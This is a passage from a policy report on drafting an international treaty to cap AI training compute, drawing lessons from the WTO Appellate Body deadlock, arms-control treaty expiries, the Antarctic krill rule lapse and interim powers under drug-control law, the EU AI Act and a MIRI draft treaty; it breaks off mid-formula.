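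The United States began opposing particular judges before the collapse. The Obama administration refused to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, an American, in 2011, and in 2016 it blocked one for Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, who had sat on many cases that went against the United States. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment. According to the WTO's *Dispute settlement* (2019), governments were divided throughout 2018 over how to replace four of the seven members. Two of the last three members finished their terms in December 2019, and the remaining member's term ended a year later.

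### Appeals into the void

Trade lawyers call an appeal to the empty body an "appeal into the void". As *Appeals after the Appellate Body* explains, WTO remedies apply only to the future, and a winning government can use them only after the appeals process ends. A government that appeals into the void therefore owes nothing for the delay and faces no authorised retaliation. In effect, every losing government has regained the veto it held under the GATT.

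The United States has used this veto too. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, February 2026) reports that it appealed a ruling on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act at the same meeting where it blocked new appointments for the 95th time. In *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (EEAS, 2026), the EU complained that Indonesia had also appealed, in a case over raw materials, after turning down the EU's offers of arbitration. At that meeting, the EU also promised to detail its own objections to another panel report once an appeal body became available.

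Counts of these appeals conflict. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) lists appeals in 25 disputes as pending at the end of 2022. In September 2026 the head of the WTO's legal affairs division also gave a total of 25, including four from the past year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). His total may be out of date or leave out appeals that the parties have since settled. Wikipedia's *Appellate Body* gives a count of 32 by April 2025, which it attributes to the WTO. If that is right, the four later appeals bring the total to at least 36.

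On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 of the WTO's 166 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start selecting new Appellate Body members, and the United States again refused. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records the exchange.

Some losing governments still accept rulings. The WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* reports that over two years members adopted five panel reports without an appeal and resolved eight other disputes themselves. They brought 22 new cases in that period, compared with 38 in 2018 alone, though 2018 was the busiest year in two decades. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a myth that the system is not functioning, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists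 priority reform* (2026). But Lester, in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*, considers it extremely difficult to enforce WTO obligations against an unwilling government. Both can be right, because the system now works mainly for governments that want a settlement.

### The American case and the replies

Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists five American complaints: that the Appellate Body ignored its 90-day deadline, let members finish cases after their terms had ended, gave opinions on questions it did not need to decide, reviewed the meaning of countries' domestic laws, and treated its own reports as precedent. The first is easy to confirm, since appeals often took longer than 90 days.

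More broadly, the United States accuses the judges of making law. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), it argues that limits on the judges protect it from rules that Congress has not approved, and says it has identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019. This objection has persisted across administrations. Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* notes that the Biden administration kept the block and wanted to reconsider the future of appeals in wider reform talks. By April 2026, the second Trump administration was asking whether a reformed system was possible.

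Speaking for the 132 members, Colombia replies that talks about reform are no reason to stop hearing appeals, and that the dispute rules require governments to fill vacancies as they arise. The text supports Colombia about the vacancies. However, the duty falls on the Dispute Settlement Body as a whole, which makes appointments only by consensus, so nobody can enforce the duty against the one member that objects.

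### Two explanations of the collapse

One explanation is that the Appellate Body stopped working because governments had to appoint its members by consensus and had no other way to fill the seats. WTO panels are part of the same system and have also angered the United States, but they still hear cases because the director-general can appoint panelists. In November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel on American tariffs, but it cannot block the request alone if Brazil repeats it at a second meeting.

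The other explanation is that automatic adoption removed the GATT veto, which had let a government reject one ruling without attacking the rest of the system. FreightWaves' *WTO dispute settlement system in 'crisis'* reports an exchange on this point from before the Appellate Body lost its quorum. The trade lawyer Terry Stewart argued that governments had little leverage over decisions they considered unfair and would look for leverage elsewhere. Hillman, by then a former Appellate Body member, answered that the WTO's General Council could overrule a decision. She is legally correct, but a binding reinterpretation of WTO rules needs the support of three quarters of the members, now about 125 governments, and they have never adopted one.

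The United States could stop the Appellate Body on its own because appointments required consensus, and it wanted to partly because rulings were adopted automatically. With a better appointment rule, it might have obstructed the body in another way. In late 2019 it also held up the WTO's budget for the following year until other members accepted deep cuts to the Appellate Body's funding. But many governments lost cases under automatic adoption and only one shut down appeals, so automatic adoption did not make the shutdown inevitable. Drafters of a compute treaty should prevent a single government from blocking appointments and give governments some lawful way to contest a new cap.

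### The interim appeal arrangement

In April 2020 a group of WTO members created the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) under Article 25 of the dispute rules, which lets two governments settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. Participants promise in advance to use arbitration for appeals against each other while the Appellate Body cannot act. They choose a standing pool of ten arbitrators, listed in WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*, and three of them hear each appeal. Their award binds both sides without a vote by the Dispute Settlement Body, so the United States cannot block it.

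Cambodia became the 62nd participant in the WTO appeal arbitration arrangement in September 2026, according to *Cambodia Joins WTO Appeal Arbitration Arrangement* (McLoone, 2026). The participants account for over 60% of world trade and include China, Brazil and the EU, whose 27 member states count individually.

Arbitrators had decided two appeals under the arrangement by March 2026. The first, in 2022, concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* (Lari-Williams, 2026) describes the second, in which the EU challenged Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. The panel sided with China, but the arbitrators reversed its finding in July 2025. Another patent dispute between the EU and China was on appeal in April 2026. Okonjo-Iweala argues that the number of appeals is a poor measure of success, because participants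 have also given up the option of blocking rulings in disputes with each other by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body.

The arrangement cannot bind governments that stay out, as the United States, India and Indonesia have. The United States says the arrangement repeats the old Appellate Body's overreach. India fears that a successful substitute would remove the pressure on Washington to restore the original. The law firm Freshfields notes that some governments have changed their own laws so that they can impose sanctions when an opponent outside the arrangement loses a case and appeals to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear the appeal.

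A similar arrangement would do less for a compute treaty. A trade award settles a dispute between two governments that have both accepted arbitration, but a compute cap adopted only by willing states would leave the largest training runs unrestricted if the United States and China stayed out.

### What has to keep running in a compute treaty

If a compute treaty adopted new caps by negative consensus, opponents of a cap would probably attack the technical body that proposes them. The table lists five things the body needs and a default for each.

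| Needed | How one party could block it | Default |
|---|---|---|
| A head and experts | Refuse to agree on successors | They stay for up to a year after their terms end, then an outside official appoints successors |
| A quorum | Keep seats empty or tell its experts to stay away | A majority of the experts in office is enough, and absence does not stop a decision |
| A budget | Refuse to approve it or to pay | The last budget continues, backed by a reserve fund |
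| Data | Withhold reports or keep inspectors out | The body uses a rate of progress set in the treaty |
| A forum for disputes | Keep it empty and then appeal to it | The new cap applies during the challenge |

The Statute of the International Court of Justice keeps judges in office until their successors take over. The Appellate Body had a narrower rule that let departing members finish their cases, but it had written that rule itself, which was one of the United States' complaints. A compute treaty should put any extension of terms in its main text and limit how long it lasts. Otherwise, a government that likes the incumbent could keep that person in office by blocking every successor.

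An outside official can then fill the seat. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the president of the convention's tribunal appoints arbitrators when one side will not. China refused to take part in the case the Philippines brought in 2013 over the South China Sea, so the president appointed four of the five arbitrators. They ruled largely for the Philippines in 2016. China rejected the ruling and criticised the appointments made by the president, who was Japanese. The default kept the case going but could not make China comply, and a similar default in a compute treaty would have the same weakness.

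**Quorum.** If a body has n seats, evenly staggered terms of L years and a quorum of q, a complete block on appointments stops it after roughly

time until the body stops = L × (n − q + 1)/n

For the Appellate Body, with seven seats, four-year terms and three members needed for an appeal, this gives 2.9 years. It actually took just under two and a half years from the first vacancy in mid-2017, partly because one member resigned early. Eight-year terms would have doubled the estimate to 5.7 years, so longer terms only delay the problem. Basing the quorum on the experts in office removes this deadline, but if one side's experts walk out, the decisions of those who remain will look partisan. The outside official could replace those who left with experts from countries that have no large AI developers.

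If the EU starts a year without an agreed budget, it can spend up to one twelfth of the previous year's amount each month. A compute treaty could copy this rule and let spending rise with the number of facilities that inspectors must visit. But the rule would not replace the lost money if a large contributor stopped paying. Parties could pay two years' contributions into a reserve fund when they join, which would give the others time to cover the missing share.

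WTO rules on anti-dumping duties let investigators rely on the "facts available" when a company withholds information, and a technical body could do something similar when a treaty party withholds data. If the treaty presumed that methods improve threefold a year and a party withheld its data for two years, the body would divide the compute cap by nine. That would give a party a reason to release data showing slower progress, but a party would still gain by withholding data that showed faster progress, so the presumed rate should be towards the high end of the estimates.

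A government should be able to challenge a new cap on the grounds that the technical body didn't follow the treaty's method for calculating it. Unlike at the WTO, the new cap should apply while the challenge continues, and the challenge should be dismissed if nobody rules on it within, say, 90 days. The outside official would also need the power to appoint the judges. Otherwise the technical body's allies could block appointments until the deadline passed, defeating even valid challenges.

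None of this lets a government resist a cap that follows the method but that it cannot accept. Drafters could let each major party delay one new cap by six months every three years. During the delay, effective compute at the old cap would grow by a factor of 1.7 if AI methods improved threefold a year, or 3.2 if they improved tenfold. That is a real drawback, but a government with a limited way to object has less reason to shut down the body that sets the cap.

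## Sunset and expiry clauses, and the risk of legal lapse

A sunset clause sets a date on which a rule or a whole treaty expires unless the parties renew it. If renewal needs consensus, one government can remove a compute threshold by withholding its consent until the date passes. By contrast, a party that blocks appointments can stop a treaty's institutions, but the treaty's rules stay in force.

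### What can expire, and what applies the next day

A compute treaty could put an end date on the number, on the annex that contains it, or on the treaty as a whole.

Suppose an article bans training above "the threshold in force", and the current threshold, 10^24 FLOP, expires on 31 December. On 1 January the ban is still law but has no figure. A government with large AI companies would probably conclude that those companies may conduct training runs of any size. A rival government could answer that no large run is lawful until the parties agree on a new threshold. Inspections would continue either way, as long as they have their own legal basis.

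An annex might contain the compute threshold, the method of counting operations, the list of approved algorithms and the cluster size at which monitoring starts. If the whole annex expires, inspectors may still have the right to enter a data centre but no agreed standard for judging what they find.

If the whole treaty ends, Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties releases the parties from any further duty to perform it, unless the treaty says otherwise or the parties agree otherwise. No other treaty limits training compute, so only national laws would remain.

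| What expires | If the text is silent | To keep the previous value | To apply a stricter value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number | A ban without a figure; inspections continue | The old number applies until the parties replace it | The article names a lower number in advance |
| The annex | Duties without definitions | The old annex applies until the parties replace it | The main text contains a short backup annex |
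| The treaty | No limit and no inspections | The parties make a separate promise | A survival clause keeps some duties alive after the treaty ends |

### Why governments want an end date

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos explained why governments might choose treaties that expire in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). In her model, two governments would both gain from cooperating but do not know how the gains will be divided. They find out as the agreement operates, and on a set date they can renegotiate it at some cost. A short term lets them correct a lopsided deal sooner, but they must renegotiate more often. A short term is worth more to them when they are more uncertain at the start. It is worth less when there is more noise, meaning changes in outcomes unrelated to the agreement, because the parties learn less before they renegotiate.

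For her later book, *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Finite terms are common in the sample, and governments use them more when the future is harder to predict. Because the data cover how governments write treaties, they are weaker evidence of what happens when a treaty reaches its end date.

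Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely, so a compute treaty involves much of the uncertainty that favours a short term. It also involves a lot of noise, because if five years pass without a disaster, the parties will not easily agree on whether the cap prevented one. In the model, governments can renegotiate if they accept the burden of doing so, but two veto players whose preferred terms are far apart may be unable to.

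A deadline can still break a deadlock if both sides dislike what follows it. In the earlier example, with caps written as exponents, party A wants 23, party B wants 25, and a cap of 24 stays in place because neither will move. Suppose the cap instead expires, and the largest runs would then reach 27, which is 4 away from A's ideal and 2 away from B's. If A makes the proposal, it can get 23, because B finds that no worse than 27. If B makes the proposal, it can get 25. Expiry therefore produces a deal, but the terms depend heavily on who proposes it. If B's ideal were instead 27, B would have no reason to renew any lower cap.

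### The NPT in 1995

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty (NPT), Koremenos's main case, entered into force in 1970 with a first term of 25 years. Countries such as Italy and West Germany had strong civilian nuclear industries and could not tell how heavily the treaty would burden them, so they resisted a permanent commitment. As a compromise, Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods.

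The conference met in New York in April 1995, and on 11 May it extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In exchange, governments that doubted the nuclear powers' commitment to disarmament got a stronger review process, disarmament principles that included a test ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

The voting rule probably mattered as much as the date. Article X let a majority of the parties decide, and more than 100 of them had sponsored indefinite extension, so no single government could block the decision. Every option in the text was also some form of extension, so opponents could argue for a shorter term but could not move to end the treaty.

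The parties could use this deadline only once. Many non-nuclear states have since complained that the nuclear powers got a permanent treaty and did not keep their side of the bargain, and the review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. A threshold that comes up for renewal every few years would preserve some leverage for the weaker parties, but it could lapse each time.

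### Nuclear limits after their treaties ended

The United States and Russia, or the Soviet Union before it, have let three nuclear agreements run out without a replacement in force.

The first was the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, which froze the number of land-based missile launchers and limited those on submarines for five years. It expired on 3 October 1977, before talks on a successor had finished. In the preceding weeks each government had declared that it would do nothing inconsistent with the agreement while the talks continued, provided the other showed the same restraint. They signed SALT II in 1979 but never brought it into force. Both still broadly kept to the limits until 1986, when the United States abandoned them. The agreement had never limited warheads, however, and both sides expanded their arsenals by fitting more warheads to each missile.

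START I, the first treaty to make deep cuts in the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 December 2009. The parties could have extended it for five years but preferred to negotiate a new one. The day before it expired, Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised to keep working in the spirit of START. Its successor, New START, took effect on 5 February 2011. For the fourteen months in between, neither country could inspect the other's weapons. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 still required each country to cut its deployed strategic warheads to 2,200 or fewer by the end of 2012, but it provided for no inspections. The gap did little harm, mainly because both governments were already below the old limits and planned to go lower.

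New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its term was ten years, with only one extension allowed, of up to five years. The parties agreed on the extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the deadline and two weeks after a new American president took office. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026.

By then, the numerical limits had remained in force after verification stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives 2023 as the year Russia stopped admitting inspectors, but in practice the required data exchange ended that year, after Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He still promised to respect the limits.

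In 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for one more year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Donald Trump did not take up the offer. He wanted a treaty that included China, which refused because its arsenal is much smaller. Fox News reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, said extending New START would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible. He objected that the treaty left out China's build-up and Russia's shorter-range weapons. These are serious complaints, but letting the treaty lapse did not limit China's build-up or Russia's shorter-range weapons either.

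Some restraint may have continued informally. TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026) quotes Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, telling parliament in February that Russia would observe the limits only as long as the United States did not exceed them. In a podcast that month, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined to hold talks under current conditions.

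Little had changed by late November. Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reports that the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance, expressed regret that nobody had acted on Putin's offer. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), from the same Russian state outlet, mentions no new limits or return of inspectors. It quotes a Russian military analyst who says that Moscow would negotiate a new treaty with mutual inspections.

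### Restraint and verification

| Agreement and end date | What followed | What each side could still check |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, October 1977 | Matching promises to keep to the limits | Missile silos and submarines, by satellite |
| START I, December 2009 | A joint statement, then New START after fourteen months | Launchers by satellite, but no inspections |
| New START, February 2026 | A conditional Russian promise that Washington did not formally accept | Launchers by satellite, but no inspections or data exchange |

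The promises of 1977 were fairly easy to trust because the limits applied to objects that satellites could count. SALT I did not rely on inspectors, so its expiry removed the legal duty but very little of the evidence. New START also limited warheads, which are hidden inside a missile's nose cone. Its inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Without inspections, each government has to rely on intelligence estimates or take the other's word.

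Even a sincere promise becomes hard to judge once the treaty's counting rules no longer apply. Experts put each country's deployed strategic warheads at about 1,700, according to Fox News. That is above New START's limit of 1,550, but both countries could have complied with the treaty at that level because it counted each bomber as one warhead regardless of how many it could carry.

Training compute, like a warhead inside a silo, is hidden from satellites. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, as Koopmanschap and Barten judged, but they cannot show whether its chips were used for one training run of 10^26 FLOP or a thousand small ones. A government might therefore keep its companies under an expired cap and still be unable to convince its rival that it had done so.

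A gap is also much more dangerous for a compute treaty than for a nuclear one. Nuclear arsenals change slowly, and in fourteen months neither country could have built enough new missiles to matter much. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed would pass MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. Over fourteen months it could perform about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, more than a thousand times the cap. Countries could dismantle excess missiles under a later treaty, but they could not reliably recall a model once someone had copied it.

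### The krill rule that lapsed

Antarctic krill fishing is a closer parallel to a deadlock over a number. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), whose 27 members decide by consensus, manages the fishery for krill, small crustaceans that whales, penguins and seals eat. Since 2009 it has had two krill rules for the southwest Atlantic, with opposite defaults when members cannot agree.

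One rule limits the total catch to 620,000 tonnes a year and stays in force until the members agree on how to divide a larger catch among small areas. The other rule, Conservation Measure 51-07, spread that total across four areas so that boats would not take all of it from the same feeding grounds. For example, no more than 25% could come from around the Antarctic Peninsula. CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-07 (2021)* (2021) required members to update or replace the rule by the end of the season. If they had not agreed by then, the rule would expire.

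The spreading rule lasted fifteen years because members kept renewing it. CCAMLR's *Interim distribution of the trigger level in the fishery for Euphausia superba* (2023) lists terms of two to five years up to 2021, then three one-year terms. The one-year terms gave any member that disliked the rule a chance to end it each year.

In 2024 the members came close to a wider deal that would have raised catch limits around the Peninsula, created a marine protected area there, improved monitoring, and kept the spreading rule for another year during preparations. The deal failed at the October meeting. The chair then proposed renewing the rule alone for one season. Most members agreed, but there was no consensus. According to CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-third meeting of the Commission* (2024), China called the expiry "a natural outcome of its text" and argued that the overall limit was precaution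 enough. Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy (2024), in *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty*, blame China and Russia for blocking renewal, while Australia later told the commission that one member had been unwilling to agree.

The effect on fishing was immediate. The table uses catches from CCAMLR's *Fishery Report 2025* (2026), in tonnes.

| | Antarctic Peninsula | South Orkney Islands | South Georgia | Total |
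|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most allowed under the old rule | 155,000 | 279,000 | 279,000 | 620,000 |
| Caught in 2023–24, the rule's last season | 164,641 | 176,789 | 156,920 | 498,350 |
| Caught in 2024–25, after it lapsed | 359,266 | 260,630 | 5,022 | 624,918 |

The fishery reached its overall limit for the first time and closed on 1 August 2025, although the season was due to run until 30 November. ASOC's *Krill fishing in the Southern Ocean is breaking records and raising alarm* (2025) confirms the closing date. CCAMLR's scientists said that sea ice and the movement of krill may have affected where boats fished, but that the Peninsula catch could not have happened under the old rule. The longer record supports them, since the catch there had stayed between about 143,000 and 165,000 tonnes for twelve seasons, close to the ceiling, and more than doubled in the first season without one.

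Voluntary restraint did not replace the old rule. At the October 2025 meeting, CCAMLR members recalled that the krill companies' association had promised to keep spreading its catch as before but had not done so. Chile's fleet left the Peninsula once the total catch there reached the old ceiling of 155,000 tonnes, but it had caught only about 4,000 tonnes in the area. The Norwegian and Chinese fleets each caught more there than the old rule had allowed for all countries combined.

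Some members then asked to bring the old rule back for one season, but others considered this a step away from the best available science, and that proposal failed too. China said that the concentrated fishing had caused no ecological harm and that the commission need not worry about it. Most members cited the scientific committee's advice that the overall limit alone was not precautionary. Because the rule had expired, its supporters needed consensus to restore it, whereas its opponents would have needed consensus to remove it if it had continued until replaced.

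The fishery closed early again in 2026, after reaching the limit on 12 August (Walters, *The krill crisis*, 2026). CCAMLR met in Hobart from 19 to 30 October and again reached no agreement on krill. Norway had proposed higher catches without success (UA.News, *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules*, 2026). Opposing camps describe the same outcome. The Russian fisheries institute said there was no consensus on dividing the 620,000 tonnes (Fishnews, *Россия отстаивала свои интересы на сессии АНТКОМ*), and a coalition of conservation groups regretted the lack of new krill measures (The Ritz Herald, *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas*, 2026). Boats can therefore compete for the 2026–27 catch across all four areas, first come, first served.

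The overall limit stayed in force through the same meetings, under the same consensus rule, because its text had no end date. Several governments wanted to raise it, but others refused without a protected area, so it stayed at 620,000 tonnes. Most members supported both rules, so whether a rule had an end date mattered more to its survival than the balance of opinion.

A CCAMLR limit has also lapsed altogether. The commission adopted no measure for Patagonian toothfish around South Georgia for the seasons from 2021–22 to 2023–24, yet its records show that boats fished there in all three years. Britain, which administers the islands, licensed boats under its own limits. Newsinfo's *Криль оказался между сетями и запретами*, which reports the Russian position at the 2026 meeting, describes the same fishery as closed since 2023. An expired compute cap could cause the same dispute, with one government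 treating the absence of a cap as permission and another treating it as a ban.

### Clauses that avoid a gap

The simplest protection is a sentence in the treaty's main text that keeps an expiring threshold in force until a new one takes effect. It should also cover the counting rules in the annex. The krill catch limit has lasted since the 1990s on this principle. The drawback for compute is that a fixed cap becomes looser in effect over time, so a party that wants a looser cap can wait. Extending the threshold also doesn't help if the treaty itself ends.

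Drafters could instead make the threshold expire into a stricter value named in advance. If a cap of 24 in the example expires into 23, A gets the cap it wants by doing nothing and will refuse every renewal. If it expires into 22, A dislikes the result too. A could then get 23 by proposing it, and B could get 24 the same way. The fallback therefore has to be stricter than any major party wants, much like a penalty default in contract law. But an unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s could reach a cap of 22 in about a week, so B might doubt that anyone could enforce it. The text should also state the exact date and number, given how long governments have argued over whether the snapback under Resolution 2231 took place.

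Staggered expiry dates would keep one failed renewal from ending all the rules at once. The cap might come up for renewal every three years, the annex every five and the treaty every fifteen, with each decision due a year before the rule ends. Deciding early would also reduce the risk that a change of government leaves only two weeks to save the treaty, as happened with New START in 2021. However, separate dates make it harder to trade a concession on one rule for a gain on another. To close a gap like the one that followed START I, the parties could apply a new treaty provisionally under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention while their parliaments consider it.

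Inspection duties should last longer than the compute threshold. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was designed this way. Its main limits on uranium enrichment were to run for 15 years, while inspectors were to monitor the country's supply of uranium ore concentrate for 25. The deal broke down after the United States left in 2018, long before either period ended, so nobody knows how well the sequence would have worked. Under New START, the limits instead stayed in force for almost six years after the last inspections.

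A compute treaty could keep declarations, chip tracking and inspectors' access in force for, say, five years after a cap lapses. The inspectors would have no breach of the cap to report, but they could tell each government how much compute the other had used, so a voluntary limit would not depend on trust alone. They could also record which models developers trained during the gap, in case a later agreement restricted those models.

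These duties should survive the end of the treaty as well as the expiry of the threshold. The Energy Charter Treaty is a precedent from investment law: it protects existing investments for 20 years after a country withdraws. A similar survival clause for inspections would need money set aside beforehand, because the parties would no longer be paying contributions. A government could still expel the inspectors, but it would be breaching a duty still in force, and the other parties would know the same day.

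## Interim values set by a technical body

A treaty can avoid both a legal gap and a frozen threshold by letting its technical body set an interim value that applies until the parties decide. The only published AI clause of this kind is Article III(4)(d)(i) of the later MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues. It lets the Director-General, who heads the technical body, change a FLOP threshold immediately if inaction poses a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the Executive Council approves an extension, which either of the Council's two members can veto. The same power covers the size of the chip clusters that inspectors monitor and the boundaries of restricted research.

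### What happens after thirty days

Suppose inspectors find that a supervised model trained with only 5 × 10^23 FLOP gives dangerous help with biological weapons. On 1 March the Director-General lowers the cap from 10^24 to 10^23. The Council's two members disagree about keeping the new figure, so the Council cannot approve it, and the cap returns to 10^24 on 31 March. A company that wanted to repeat the run has had to wait a month. With 1,000 H100s at full speed, it could finish in the first week of April.

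Even the thirty days are uncertain, because each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The notes to the article also apply that veto to the body's rapid decisions, but the draft does not specify whether a member may use it on the first day.

A thirty-day change to the cluster size limit would achieve even less. Scher and colleagues give governments 120 days to find and register their clusters when the agreement starts. If the Director-General halved the limit from sixteen H100s to eight, the order would probably lapse before most owners had declared their chips.

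Two other powers in the draft could matter more in a deadlock because neither expires. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, the technical body can pause "a training run or class of training runs" until it considers them safe. It might define the class as every run above 10^23 FLOP, which would amount to a lower cap, though a Council member could veto this too. The American and Chinese inspectors hold the other power. Either side can refuse to approve a run above the 10^22 trigger, and the article does not specify grounds for refusal. The government that lost the vote on 31 March could tell its inspectors to refuse every run above 10^23. The other government could then refuse every run above 10^22, even harmless ones.

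The draft neither permits nor forbids the Director-General to reissue an order that has lapsed. If reissue were unlimited, the Director-General could keep an interim value in force permanently, without Council approval, by issuing twelve or thirteen orders a year. A ban on reissue would be too strict if tests revealed a new danger after the first order lapsed. A sensible rule would allow a second order only if it were based on evidence that the Council had not seen when it considered the first.

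The wording also allows increases, since it refers to "changes" and not reductions. A Director-General might use it to raise the cap, arguing that defenders urgently need a stronger model to find software flaws before attackers do. The emergency power should only allow reductions, and any increase should go through the normal procedure. In thirty days at a higher cap, a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could perform about 10^26 operations, a hundred times the normal limit, and the resulting model would outlast the order. A mistaken reduction would delay developers by a month.

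### Provisional powers over drugs and disease

For decades, other regimes have given temporary powers to expert or executive bodies. These regimes differ most in what happens when governments disagree about the next step.

| Power | Trigger | Duration | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, Article III | Inaction poses a security risk | 30 days | Either Council member can stop an extension |
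| 1961 drug convention, Article 3 | A government or the World Health Organization (WHO) reports a substance that may need control | Until the UN drugs commission makes its final decision | The commission, by majority vote |
| 1971 drug convention, Article 2 | A similar report about a psychotropic substance | Each government decides, pending the commission's decision | Each government for itself |
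| International Health Regulations, Article 15 | WHO's head declares an international health emergency | 3 months, renewable | None needed, because the advice does not bind |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | The threshold no longer reflects the state of the art | Until the next amendment | The European Parliament or the Council of the EU, by majority |

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs has the strongest interim rule. While WHO assesses a new substance, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 governments, may order all parties to apply Schedule I controls, which cover drugs such as heroin and cocaine. The order needs only a majority of the members voting and lasts until the commission decides whether to list the substance. A deadlock therefore leaves the provisional controls in place, the reverse of the MIRI rule.

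Governments kept more control under the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances. Each party must consider applying provisional controls to a newly reported substance, but the commission cannot require it to apply them. If a compute treaty copied this rule, the cap would stay the same for any government that saw no need to change it.

American drug law has an equivalent with a much longer term than thirty days. The attorney general can place a substance under temporary control for two years, with a possible one-year extension, to avoid an imminent hazard. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power to control a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl. Congress extended the order several times and made the controls permanent in July 2025. The two-year term gave officials time to collect evidence, but the repeated extensions show how an emergency measure can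 become the status quo without a settled decision.

Under the International Health Regulations, WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless its director-general extends them, and they may not continue past the second annual World Health Assembly after the emergency was declared. But WHO declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and, after reassessing it every few months, was still extending its recommendations in 2025. Governments have tolerated this partly because they can ignore the advice. In January 2020 WHO recommended no travel restrictions over the new coronavirus, and dozens of countries imposed them within weeks. An interim compute cap would have to be binding to be useful, so governments would probably fight over each extension.

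### The European Commission's unused power

The closest existing power over a compute threshold is in Article 51(3) of the AI Act. It requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient.

The Commission does this through a delegated act, a legal measure that it adopts alone under powers granted by the legislature. Article 97 gives Parliament and the Council three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three months. An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council. This process is slower than the MIRI Director-General's, but if both institutions are too divided to object, the new threshold takes effect and stays in force.

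The European Commission appears not to have used its power to update the threshold by late 2026. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on local firms, and that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April 2026, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes postponed rules for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and stronger enforcement. A copy of Article 51 from early September still gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP.

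A technical body may leave a threshold unchanged even when no single government can veto its decisions. In the AI Act, the words "when necessary" let the Commission decide whether to revise the threshold at all. The Commission also has less need to revise it, because the Act lets it classify an individual model as a systemic risk if the model falls below the threshold but has equivalent capabilities. A treaty could require the technical body to publish a new calculation on fixed dates, so that it would at least have to explain why it was keeping the old figure.

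### Why governments that disagree might delegate

Two governments that cannot agree on a number might still let someone else choose it. Callander and Krehbiel (2014) explain why in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*. In their model, gridlock stops legislators from correcting a rule whose effects drift over time, and this drift makes them willing to hand the rule to an agency.

*Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012 draft) sets out a mathematical model with two periods. A legislature can change a law only if two pivotal legislators agree, one whose ideal outcome is l and one whose ideal is a higher value, r. The existing law produces an outcome, s, that lies between l and r, in the gridlock interval. Between the periods, a shock raises or lowers the law's outcome by γ, with equal odds. Each legislator's loss is the square of the distance between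 the outcome and her ideal, so she dislikes large misses much more than small ones. Everyone knows the agency's ideal outcome, a.

If the legislators keep the law, the shock moves its outcome and gridlock stops them from moving it back. If they delegate, the agency adjusts the policy after the shock and delivers a in both periods. The expected losses of the legislator at l are

with a fixed law: 2(s − l)² + γ²

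with delegation: 2(a − l)²

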